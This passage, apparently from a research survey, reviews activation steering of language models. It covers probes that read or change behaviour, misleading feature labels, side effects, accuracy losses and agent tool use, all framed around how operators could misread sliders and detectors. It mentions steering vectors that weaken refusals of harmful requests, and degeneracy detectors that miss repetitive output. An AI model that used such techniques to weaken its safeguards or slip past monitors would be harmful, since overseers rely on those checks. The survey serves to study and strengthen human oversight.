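For all four attributes, the reading probes were better at measuring the attribute and the control probes were better at changing the chatbot's answers. The gaps are small, however. Over all 120 questions, the control probes succeeded 117 times and the reading probes 105 times, and for socioeconomic status the difference was a single question. A success also shows only that the two settings led to recognisably different answers. When Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct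 flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. GPT-4 could easily match such an answer to its setting even though the answer would mislead the user.

The difference is much larger in the benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well directions for 500 concepts could detect those concepts and steer answers towards them in two small models from Google's Gemma family. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. A zero on any of these made the whole score zero.

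| Method | As a gauge (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | As a lever (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe and the mean difference detect a concept almost equally well, but the mean difference is more than twice as effective at steering the model. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept makes them far better at detection but slightly worse at steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features whose activity best matches a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

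Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked at individual features to find out why. They gave each feature one score for detecting certain words in the input and another for making the same words more likely in the output, and few features scored high on both. Features that detect words were mostly in the first half of the model's layers, while those that drive the output were mostly in the last third. One feature responded to the word "primary", but turning it up had no useful effect, and at a high setting the model wrote "school" over and over. Another steered the model smoothly toward writing about hair, although the words that activated it most were unrelated to hair. A developer who named that control after the texts that activate it would mislabel it.

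### What this means for someone watching the gauge

Suppose the interface for the software agent shows a caution gauge next to the caution slider. If both use the same direction at the same layer, the projection formula guarantees that raising the slider by 5 raises the reading by 5, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The higher reading confirms only that the slider is connected, but the operator may well take it as proof that the agent has become more cautious.

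If the developer picks the best direction for steering and the best direction for measuring, the gauge no longer follows the slider exactly. In the two-activation example, a push of 5 along the lever (1, 0) raises the reading on the gauge (1, −1), scaled to length 1, by only about 3.5. An operator who expects the gauge to match the slider might conclude that the model is resisting and push harder, although the lever has had its full effect.

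Both designs do poorly on step 5 of the cockpit test, which checks whether the display would correct an operator's false belief before the machine's behaviour does. A gauge that measures what the agent does, such as the number of errors it reports per hour, would do better. These are inferences from the arithmetic, since nobody appears to have tested how operators read such a gauge.

TalkTuner uses the same bar to display and control an attribute. The bar shows a percentage measured from the model's activations until the user clicks an arrow to pin the attribute at 100% or 0%. The bar then shows the user's command, which the system carries out with a different probe. The dashboard marks the bar as "Pinned", so an attentive user can tell whether it shows a measurement or a command.

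### How well the levers work

In AxBench, sliders built on sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165, while prompting scored 0.894. Even the mean difference, which takes only a few dozen examples of each kind to compute, beat the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that result. In their tests on the larger of the two Gemma models, features steered about as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model with little compute, but still less well than prompting. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model in AxBench.

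The two tests differ mainly in how they pair features with concepts. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random from a public list of feature labels, which a language model wrote after reading the texts that activate each feature. They concede that such labels tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen started from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, excluded rare tags, excluded features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags from each forum.

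Other differences probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the feature at a set value, whereas Wu and colleagues added its direction to the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature. This can't explain the gap, because *AXBENCH* describes choosing the best strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all of them. When they ran 100 randomly chosen features with public labels through their own set-up, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from better pairs of features and labels. Part of it may also come from easier concepts, because prompting scored higher on the new labels too.

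Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features chosen only for how well they detected their tags steered nearly as well as features they had also checked for an effect on the output. A feature that reliably detects a common topic therefore has a fair chance of steering toward it.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. AxBench is closer to the case of an operator who wants a slider for a particular concept and gets whatever feature has that label. Jørgensen and Hansen's test resembles a fixed menu of sliders that a developer has picked because they work. Arad and colleagues got a similar improvement by dropping features with little effect on the output, which raised the score at one layer of the larger model from 0.293 to 0.546. But even a mild version of their filter removes about 60% of features, so an operator who needs one of the missing concepts has no slider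 for it.

Newer steering methods are now largely as effective as prompting. The method from Xenos and colleagues beat six other steering methods on every model and benchmark they tried. It also beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion, though prompting scored higher on AxBench (0.97 against 0.78 on one model).

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by studying what a prompt does to the activations. They found that an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate the prompt. At every layer, it computes

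h′ = h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × v

where w, b and v are all learned. This scored 1.120 on AxBench against 1.075 for prompting on the larger Gemma model, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one, where the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question. It did not consistently beat prompting at following instructions about format. On the larger model, prompting got 85.7% of those right and the best steering method 71.9%, while steering and prompting together reached 93.1%.

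All of these scores come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the systems that now do long programming jobs. The scores are also based on written answers rather than an agent's actions.

The formula from Heyman and Vandeputte uses one direction, w, to measure whether to steer and another, v, to steer. This separation seems to be part of why the formula works so well, but it also makes the slider harder to interpret. The operator sets only α, and the model's own activations determine how strongly the control steers at each token. Where h · w + b is zero or less, the control doesn't steer at any slider setting.

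## When one control produces different behaviour at different settings

An operator who moves a slider usually expects more of the named concept in one direction and less in the other. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers steered two small Qwen models toward refusing requests. The models refused more unsafe requests as the steering coefficient rose to about 0.3 to 0.5. Beyond that, these refusals fell almost to zero, so an operator who pushed the slider to the end to get the strictest possible model would get one that refuses hardly any unsafe requests. The researchers attribute the drop to very strong steering disrupting the model's reasoning, so some of the responses that weren't refusals may be damaged text rather than helpful answers.

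A control can also do something its label doesn't mention while the text stays readable, and this is harder to notice.

### Why a label can miss the effect

The usual label for a sparse autoencoder feature describes the texts that activate it, but an operator needs to know what turning the feature up or down will do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model write about war. The connection makes sense in hindsight, given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but an operator with a slider labelled "business competition" would not expect the model to write about battles.

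In one test of how often labels fail to describe a feature's effect on output, a language model received a feature's label and three sets of texts. One set came from turning up that feature, and the other two came from turning up random features. The model had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in a small Gemma model, labels based on texts that activate the feature led to the right set only 49.2% of the time.

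Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two labels by hand for each of 100 features, one based on the texts that activate the feature and one based on the words it promotes. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the second label was a broader version of the first. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The true mismatch is probably larger, because the researchers compared only labels that had already passed tests of how well they described the feature's inputs and outputs.

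Sometimes a control moves behaviour in the opposite direction from the one its developer intended. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined a statistical coefficient that can be used to select features for a task. Across four sets of results, the coefficient had the opposite sign to the measured steering effect for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs. A developer who relied on it could easily build a slider that works in reverse.

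Arad and colleagues found that features that both detect and promote a word tend to produce words that commonly occur next to the expected one, even though these features look safer. Turning up a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The effect may also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering effects varied with the input and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

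### A disclaimer control that removes disclaimers

Developers commonly check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this fills in one cell of a much larger grid. The grid's columns are steering coefficients, and its rows are the feature alone, the feature together with others, and random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. They tested parts of this grid on the models Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

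One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the texts that activated it most often opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and repeated each question 12 times at each of five coefficients. A coefficient of 500 adds a vector about a third as long as a typical activation at that layer.

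| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of vocabulary (unsteered = 1) | Answers without heavy repetition | Answers flagged by the standard detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% | 2.1% |

Turning up the disclaimer feature removed the disclaimers. At +500, the model answered the question about sentience by writing that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

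The drop to 0% at +1000 is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because the model had lost most of its vocabulary at that setting and wrote nothing coherent, with or without a disclaimer. The result at +500 is better evidence, but only 12 of the 96 answers there were free of heavy repetition. Most began in the contemplative voice and then repeated the same phrases.

The result on Gemma is cleaner because turning down a feature with a similar label changed the model's voice while the text stayed fluent. At a coefficient of 0, 97.2% of 36 answers contained a disclaimer and 5.6% used a collective "we". At −200, 61.1% contained a disclaimer and all 36 used "we". Vocabulary at that setting was almost as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers had no heavy repetition.

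In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results, every answer used "we" and most still included a disclaimer. This suggests a milder change than the one they describe, in which the "we" voice replaces the disclaimer. An operator could correctly infer from the label that turning the feature down would reduce disclaimers, but could not have foreseen the more obvious change, the switch to "we".

It is unclear how common such changes are. The researchers closely studied two other Qwen features and found no such change in either. The first produced more philosophical vocabulary as the coefficient rose, with a slight drop at the end. The second seemed to reverse at +1000, but 88.9% of its texts at that setting were broken.

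A follow-up screen covered the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective answers from others, using 12,000 generated texts and a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered text was words repeated with commas between them. To be flagged, a feature had to produce steered text in which its usual vocabulary became rarer but which remained predictable to the unsteered model. The disclaimer feature at +500, which prompted the screen, fails both conditions, so the screen could not have found it.

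In a second search, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for settings at which the model's choice of nouns changed most. Language models reviewed the ten largest changes and rejected them all as degenerate text. These presumably included the disclaimer feature at +500, which had the second-largest change. The researchers conclude that Qwen starts repeating itself before its voice can change cleanly, and they don't estimate how often labels are incomplete. The evidence for a coherent change of voice under one control therefore comes mainly from a single feature in a model with two billion parameters.

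### Controls that are safe only one at a time

For the grid's second row, the researchers tested combinations of three features with nearly independent directions: the disclaimer feature and two others labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". They gave Qwen three introspective prompts and three practical ones, about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres.

Turning any one of the three features down to −500 left the practical answers intact. With all three at −500, some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes where the content should have been, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts.

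Three pushes together are stronger than one, so their combined strength might have caused the damage. To check, the researchers tried 50 random directions at a strength that disturbed the activations about as much as the three features did together. Only 6 of 2,400 texts appeared to contain the codes, and five of those were loops or ordinary text in parentheses. All seven cases from the combined features were real.

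The random directions still damaged some texts. The standard detector flagged 8.5% of them as degenerate, against 4.2% for the combined features. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 texts, but one set produced degenerate text 54.2% of the time. The direction of a push therefore affects the kind of damage as well as how often it occurs.

Combining the features may matter more than pushing one of them harder, but this is less certain. The philosophy feature alone, at −1000, produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, and with counts this small the difference from 7 of 72 could be partly chance. On Llama, turning down three features together damaged 20.8% of practical answers, while turning down one equally hard damaged 12.5%, and these rates are also too close to tell apart. The result was clearer on Gemma, where turning up three features together damaged 58.3% of practical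 answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of equal strength and none for one feature at the same coefficient.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a rule of thumb to predict whether turning features up or down would cause the damage, and it was right for one of the three models. So an operator who has tried three sliders separately still doesn't know what they do together, and may not be able to guess whether turning them up or down is safer.

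### Why the detector reported no problem

In the first table, the standard detector flags 0% of answers at +500, although most of them repeat themselves heavily. It counts a text as degenerate only if the text has fewer than 20 characters, contains the same word at least six times in a row, or contains the same character at least 21 times in a row.

Suppose a model writes "I ponder on the nature of thought and its implications" five times. No word follows itself, so none of the rules applies. But the text has only 10 different words out of 50, a ratio of 0.2. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured variety of vocabulary by comparing this ratio with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. When they raised the three Qwen features together to +500, variety on the practical prompts fell to 0.35 of normal and every text was heavily repetitive, but the detector again reported 0%.

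Another common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It can make the problem worse, because repetition is easier to predict than a real change of voice. On a closely related score used by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the disclaimer feature's answers at +500 were 6.8 times as surprising as normal and failed the check. The words repeated with commas were only 1.3 times as surprising and passed.

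*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) reports the same problem in a Qwen model steered toward formality. At one setting the model wrote "singularly singular" over and over, but the text's perplexity was only 1.15 times normal, so it escaped a rule that discarded text only above 10 times normal. Scoring the text with a second model didn't help. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that perplexity did not fully track the loss of coherence. In its tests, text broke down sooner and more sharply when researchers pushed a model toward an extreme persona than toward neutral, so equal distances up and down a slider may not be equally safe.

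Measuring vocabulary variety catches repeated phrases but misses other faults. When the three Qwen features were turned down to −1000, variety was still 95% of normal, but the standard detector flagged 30.6% of the texts. A useful health indicator would need both measures, and perhaps more. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their cut-off for heavy repetition by looking at examples and have not checked it against human ratings.

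"0% degenerate" means only that the text contains no loops of a few particular kinds. An operator could reasonably take it to mean that the slider is at a safe setting, even if they know exactly where the slider is. The figure would be even harder to interpret for a software agent, because healthy code and logs repeat themselves. A vocabulary measure would mean little without a comparison with the unsteered agent's work on the same task.

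### Labelling and choosing features by their effects

If labels based on the texts that activate a feature are unreliable, developers can base labels on the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One uses the feature's direction to calculate which words it should promote. The other turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and records which words become more or less likely. A language model then writes a label from the resulting word lists.

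In the test with three sets of texts, these labels succeeded 56.5% and 54.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels from activating texts. Combining the methods raised the success rate to about 66%, but about a third of the labels still didn't identify the right text. The methods also work only for effects that show up as particular words, so they might miss a change such as an agent checking its work less often.

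Developers can also choose features by their effect on the output. Arad and colleagues give a model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn a feature up strongly. They then calculate

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked word among those the feature should promote, r is that word's rank among all possible next words, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the word's probability rises from negligible to 0.6, putting it in first place, the feature scores about 0.6.

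As the previous section described, keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 nearly doubled the steering score at one layer of the larger Gemma model. The gain was much smaller at a later layer, from 0.387 to 0.470, perhaps because features there already tend to drive the output. The average number of promoted words per text also rose, from about 0.5 or 0.6 with no filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 with a very strict one.

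Even effective features can respond differently to the same slider setting. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features whose directions have many close neighbours can make a model refuse requests at a much smaller coefficient than isolated features. Steering along one direction also steers partly along its neighbours, which strengthens the behaviour if they favour it too. A developer could calculate how close each feature's neighbours are before any steering, then rescale the sliders so that equal settings have more similar effects.

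A label based on effects would probably have warned an operator about the Qwen disclaimer feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked language models to label the feature from either the four texts that activated it most or 12 texts written with the feature steered at +500, without telling them which set they had. Two labellers who saw the steered texts independently wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic".

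But the two labellers who saw the activating texts wrote about introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers, so the original label may have been poor. An operator whose slider was labelled "introspection" would not be very surprised when the model became more introspective at +500. The Qwen example is therefore weaker evidence against labels based on activating texts in general.

Labels based on effects also cover only the settings that someone tried. Arad and colleagues score a feature using one strong push on one opening phrase. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pool texts from four strengths, so their test can't show whether the effect changes between them. They also only turn features up. Gemma's "we" voice appeared when the researchers turned the feature down, which neither test would have covered.

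### Is the change of voice a mode?

The five-step test from the cockpit research can be applied to a slider that controls the Qwen disclaimer feature:

1. **States.** The measurements suggest disclaimers between about −500 and 0, a contemplative voice around +500 and broken text toward both ends. With only five settings tested, the borders are unknown. The slider moves only when the operator moves it, so there are no indirect mode changes.
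2. **What the operator can see.** The display shows the label, the slider's position and a detector reading of 0% at both 0 and +500. The operator can also read the answers.
3. **What the operator believes.** Going by the label, a higher setting should give more disclaimers.
4. **States that look alike.** The slider's position distinguishes 0 from +500, so an operator who knows what each setting does can predict the result. This would no longer hold if the interface hid the other sliders, because the effect of turning one feature down depends on whether the others are down too.
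5. **False beliefs.** Moving from 0 to +500 should increase disclaimers according to the operator's belief, but it cuts them from 87.5% to 34.4%. Neither the label nor the detector corrects the belief, so the operator has to notice it in the answers.

The slider passes the fourth step and fails the fifth. Its problem is a misleading label rather than a hidden state.

Whether the settings are separate modes depends on how we define a mode. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, define a mode by what a system may do from now on, ignoring differences that don't matter for safety. By that definition, which is close to the one used so far, any setting with an important enough effect is a separate mode. If it matters whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, then 0 and +500 are different modes.

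A narrower definition, which Bredereke and Lankenau quote from Leveson and colleagues, requires modes to be mutually exclusive sets of behaviours. The Gemma results don't fit this definition. As the coefficient fell from 0 to −100, −200 and −400, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 77.8%, 61.1% and 2.8%. The share with the "we" voice rose much faster, from 5.6% to 86.1% at −100 and 100% at −200. At both of those settings, most answers had a disclaimer and the "we" voice. The two tendencies seem to respond to the same coefficient at different rates, so on present evidence the change is a nonlinear response rather than a switch between modes in this narrower sense.

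How a developer describes the control depends on whether it has distinct modes or a gradual response. If there were two distinct modes, the display could name the active one. With a gradual response, the developer has to measure the behaviour at many settings and decide which differences to name. Rushby suggests a similar simplification for aircraft systems, where an analyst can replace the exact altitude with whether the aircraft is close to its target. But an autopilot's designers know where that boundary is, while the developer of a slider has to find the equivalent boundaries by experiment.

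An operator can avoid being surprised without knowing how the model behaves at every setting. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, someone who knows they can't predict what a system will do is not surprised by any outcome they allowed for. If a slider marked the range above +300 as untested, the operator still couldn't predict the model's behaviour there, but the slider would no longer encourage a false prediction.

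## Side effects, and controls tuned in chat but used on agents

A slider can work as labelled and still change behaviours that the operator isn't watching. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered a small Gemma model toward security hardening. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the model's initiative also rose by 0.92 points on a scale from 1 to 4. An operator who turned this control up and checked only for better security would have no reason to look for actions that nobody requested.

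Side effects arise because other behaviours depend on some of the activations that the steering vector shifts. A gauge for the steered concept measures only one direction, so it can't show how those behaviours changed.

### Measuring how controls affect each other

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal, and computed a mean-difference vector for each in three models. They kept a vector as a control only if it reliably changed its own behaviour. They then measured every control's effect on all the behaviours:

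1. For each control, they found the widest range of coefficients over which the text did not degenerate.
2. At five strengths within that range, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts, which included coding problems, angry customers and borderline harmful requests.
3. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the coefficient rose, then averaged the slopes.

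The effect of control i on behaviour j is

Δ_ij = w_i × M_ij

where M_ij is the average slope and w_i is the width of the control's range. If a score rises by 5 points per unit of coefficient and the range is 0.1 wide, the effect is half a point. The table of these effects is called a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each control and a column for each behaviour. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

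| Model | Working controls | Significant side effects | Share of tested pairs | Side effects per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 1,124 | 33% | about 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 1,676 | 49% | about 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 1,562 | 50% | about 33 |

The median significant effect is 0.20 to 0.25 points, small enough that an operator reading a few answers could easily miss it. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

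Many controls also have similar effects. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from brief answers to responses in which the model takes more initiative, explains more and gives more examples. An operator with ten sliders may therefore have far fewer than ten independent controls. But about half of the significant side effects barely change when this pattern is removed, so verbosity doesn't explain all of them.

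### Forecasting side effects

Steering vectors that point in similar directions don't necessarily have similar side effects, so a developer can't reliably predict side effects by comparing vectors. Across the three models, the cosine similarity between directions explained 1%, 6% and 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of five variants reached 23%.

Similarity scores can mispredict side effects partly because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A similarity score gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of them wrong in these pairs.

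Some behaviours also change easily no matter which control the operator uses. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the control alone explained 5% to 15%. The angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how sensitive a behaviour is. Ong and colleagues found that a common safety check, in which developers see whether a new vector points away from the refusal direction, did not predict the vector's measured effect on refusals.

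Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for one behaviour, r_j is a linear probe that detects the other behaviour a few layers later, and W is a map that estimates how a change in the activations travels between those layers. Because the forecast uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, swapping the behaviours gives a different prediction. Training the forecast takes at most about 2,000 ordinary answers and no steering.

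For a control not used to build the forecast, the predicted ranking of side effects had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Ranking by raw cosine similarity gave 0.14 to 0.28. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

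A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test, but between a fifth and a third of its strongest warnings predict a change in the wrong direction. The forecast was also worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that other controls had changed most, although a developer can only make that list after a lot of steering. All of the scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours by hand, the agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four.

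### What steering costs in accuracy

Steering can also make a model worse at its tasks. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lets a user describe a behaviour in words and get a control for it. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each feature.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 14 requested behaviours, including being funny, concise and misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. Another language model rated their reasoning from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

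| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

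The loss of accuracy varied greatly with the behaviour. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, but steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the level expected from guessing on questions with four options. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model didn't answer in the required format, which counted as wrong.

An operator would probably notice the smaller model's broken text. The larger model's errors are harder to notice, because its typical steered answer stayed mostly coherent while its accuracy fell by 12 points. Coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 in both models, so readable text is weak evidence that the answer is right.

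The comparison makes prompting look better than it should, though. On the larger model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points over no intervention, and it's easy to preserve accuracy when behaviour changes so little. Sprejer and colleagues also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, addressed this problem by varying the strength of each adjustable method and comparing its side effects at different levels of concept expression. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured side effects on mathematics, knowledge, refusals and social bias, among other things. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting on either model without also causing more side effects overall.

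The method that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate a prompt beat prompting on AxBench, but AxBench checks only the concept, relevance and fluency, so its scores can miss other side effects. In the broader test, a version of the method raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but the normalised side-effect scores got worse, dropping by 0.12 on average.

Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in four languages that the developers of the controls hadn't used. The steered concept often appeared as strongly as before, but the side effects grew, mainly because answers became less relevant and less fluent. An operator who checked only whether the concept still appeared would therefore miss the larger side effects.

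### How steering can make a model overlook the question

Steering can cause these losses by pulling a model's attention away from the words it needs. When a language model writes a token, each attention head scores every earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from that earlier token. The head then turns the scores into weights that set how much each token contributes.

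Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a type of steering that adds a vector r to the queries. This changes the score of token j by

δ_j = λ (r · k_j) / √d

where λ is the steering strength, k_j is the token's key and d is the length of the query. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged, but keys differ, so some tokens gain at the expense of others.

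Suppose a maths problem states the price of a pizza, and an attention head gives the price token a score of 3 and a filler word a score of 1. If these are the only two tokens, the price gets 88% of the attention weight. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, each token gets 50%. In one real case, a model steered toward seeking power wrote that the problem didn't give the price of the pizza, although it did.

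Luo and colleagues' remedy, SKOP, starts from ordinary tasks on which the model relies heavily on a few tokens. It finds the parts of the steering vector that would shift attention from those tokens to the rest and removes them, but only in the 20% of attention heads most at risk. This is how it did on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Unsteered | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
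|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Truthfulness, when steered toward it | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |

SKOP recovered about 88% of the average loss on the first four tests and kept nearly all of the steering effect. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes most of the damage from query steering. The result doesn't explain Auto Steer's losses, because changing features affects much more than the queries. Luo and colleagues leave other kinds of steering to future work.

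In another test, the model had to retrieve facts hidden in long texts while a control steered it to put its answers in quotation marks. With ordinary query steering, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at about 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000, and retrieval fell from 99.5% to 72.6%. SKOP did better at 16,000 tokens, with 71.6% of answers in quotation marks and 88.2% retrieval. An agent's record of its own work can easily grow that long, so a fixed slider setting might have less effect and do more damage as a job goes on.

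### Side effects on what an agent does

All of these measurements come from single answers. An agent chooses tools, reads the results and acts again, so a side effect can change its actions as well as its writing.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model through 50 tasks of up to five turns each. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap prepared the tools' responses in advance. The 1,800 runs tested controls for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference.

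Without steering, the agent asked the user 1.04 questions per task and made 0.30 other tool calls. With the autonomy control at 2, it asked 0.12 questions and made 2.10 other calls, as the label suggests. But Yap found that all five controls mainly changed how much the agent acted alone instead of turning to the user. Even turning up deference made the agent ask fewer questions and use other tools more. Yap had defined deference as taking instructions literally and not challenging the user, which doesn't require asking questions, but an operator who saw only the label would probably expect more of them.

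The evidence for a single shared tendency is weaker than it looks, because Yap measured most of the traits by counting the same few tool calls. An agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two measures had to move in opposite directions. A test that also examined the quality of the agent's work might have found more differences between the controls.

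Risk calibration is the closest of the five to the caution slider in the invented example. It reduced the agent's questions without increasing its other actions, and the agent used no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) likewise reports that steering five models to use fewer tools made them worse at recovering details the user had left out, which suggests that some of the missing tool calls would have been useful.

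### The same setting in chat and in an agent

Developers often tune a control in conversation, where each test needs only one answer, and then use it on an agent. The gain compares its effects in the two settings:

gain = effect in the agent / effect in chat

A gain of 2 means that the control has twice as much effect in the agent as in chat. But a control can differ between the two settings in its efficacy, which is the size of its maximum effect, and in its potency, which is how little steering it needs. Researchers can measure potency as the coefficient that produces half of the maximum effect.

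Suppose the caution slider reduces careless edits by

E × α² / (α² + D²) percentage points

where α is the slider setting, E is the efficacy and D is the setting that gives half the maximum effect. In chat, let E be 60 and D be 6. In the agent, let E be 45 and D be 3, so the control is more potent but has a lower ceiling.

| Slider setting | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
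| 3 | 12 points | 22.5 points | 1.9 |
| 6 | 30 points | 36 points | 1.2 |
| 12 | 48 points | 42.4 points | 0.9 |

A developer who tested the slider only at 3 would conclude that the agent is nearly twice as sensitive to it, while one who tested only at 12 would conclude that the agent is slightly less sensitive. Measuring the gain at one setting can't distinguish a change in potency from a change in efficacy.

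Real gains vary widely too. For vectors that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, the average gain over several strengths was 2.00 on Gemma-2-9B, 1.41 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 on Yi-1.5-9B. On three other models, it was too close to 1 to tell whether the agent setting made any difference. In all five cases where the gain could be compared over a finer range of strengths, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, as in the invented table. These figures cover a narrow set of behaviours in small models with simulated tools, so they don't provide a conversion factor for other sliders.

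The steering direction remained readable in those agents at close to its strength in chat, or above it. A gauge that a developer had checked in chat could therefore show the expected reading while the agent responded twice or half as strongly as the operator intended.

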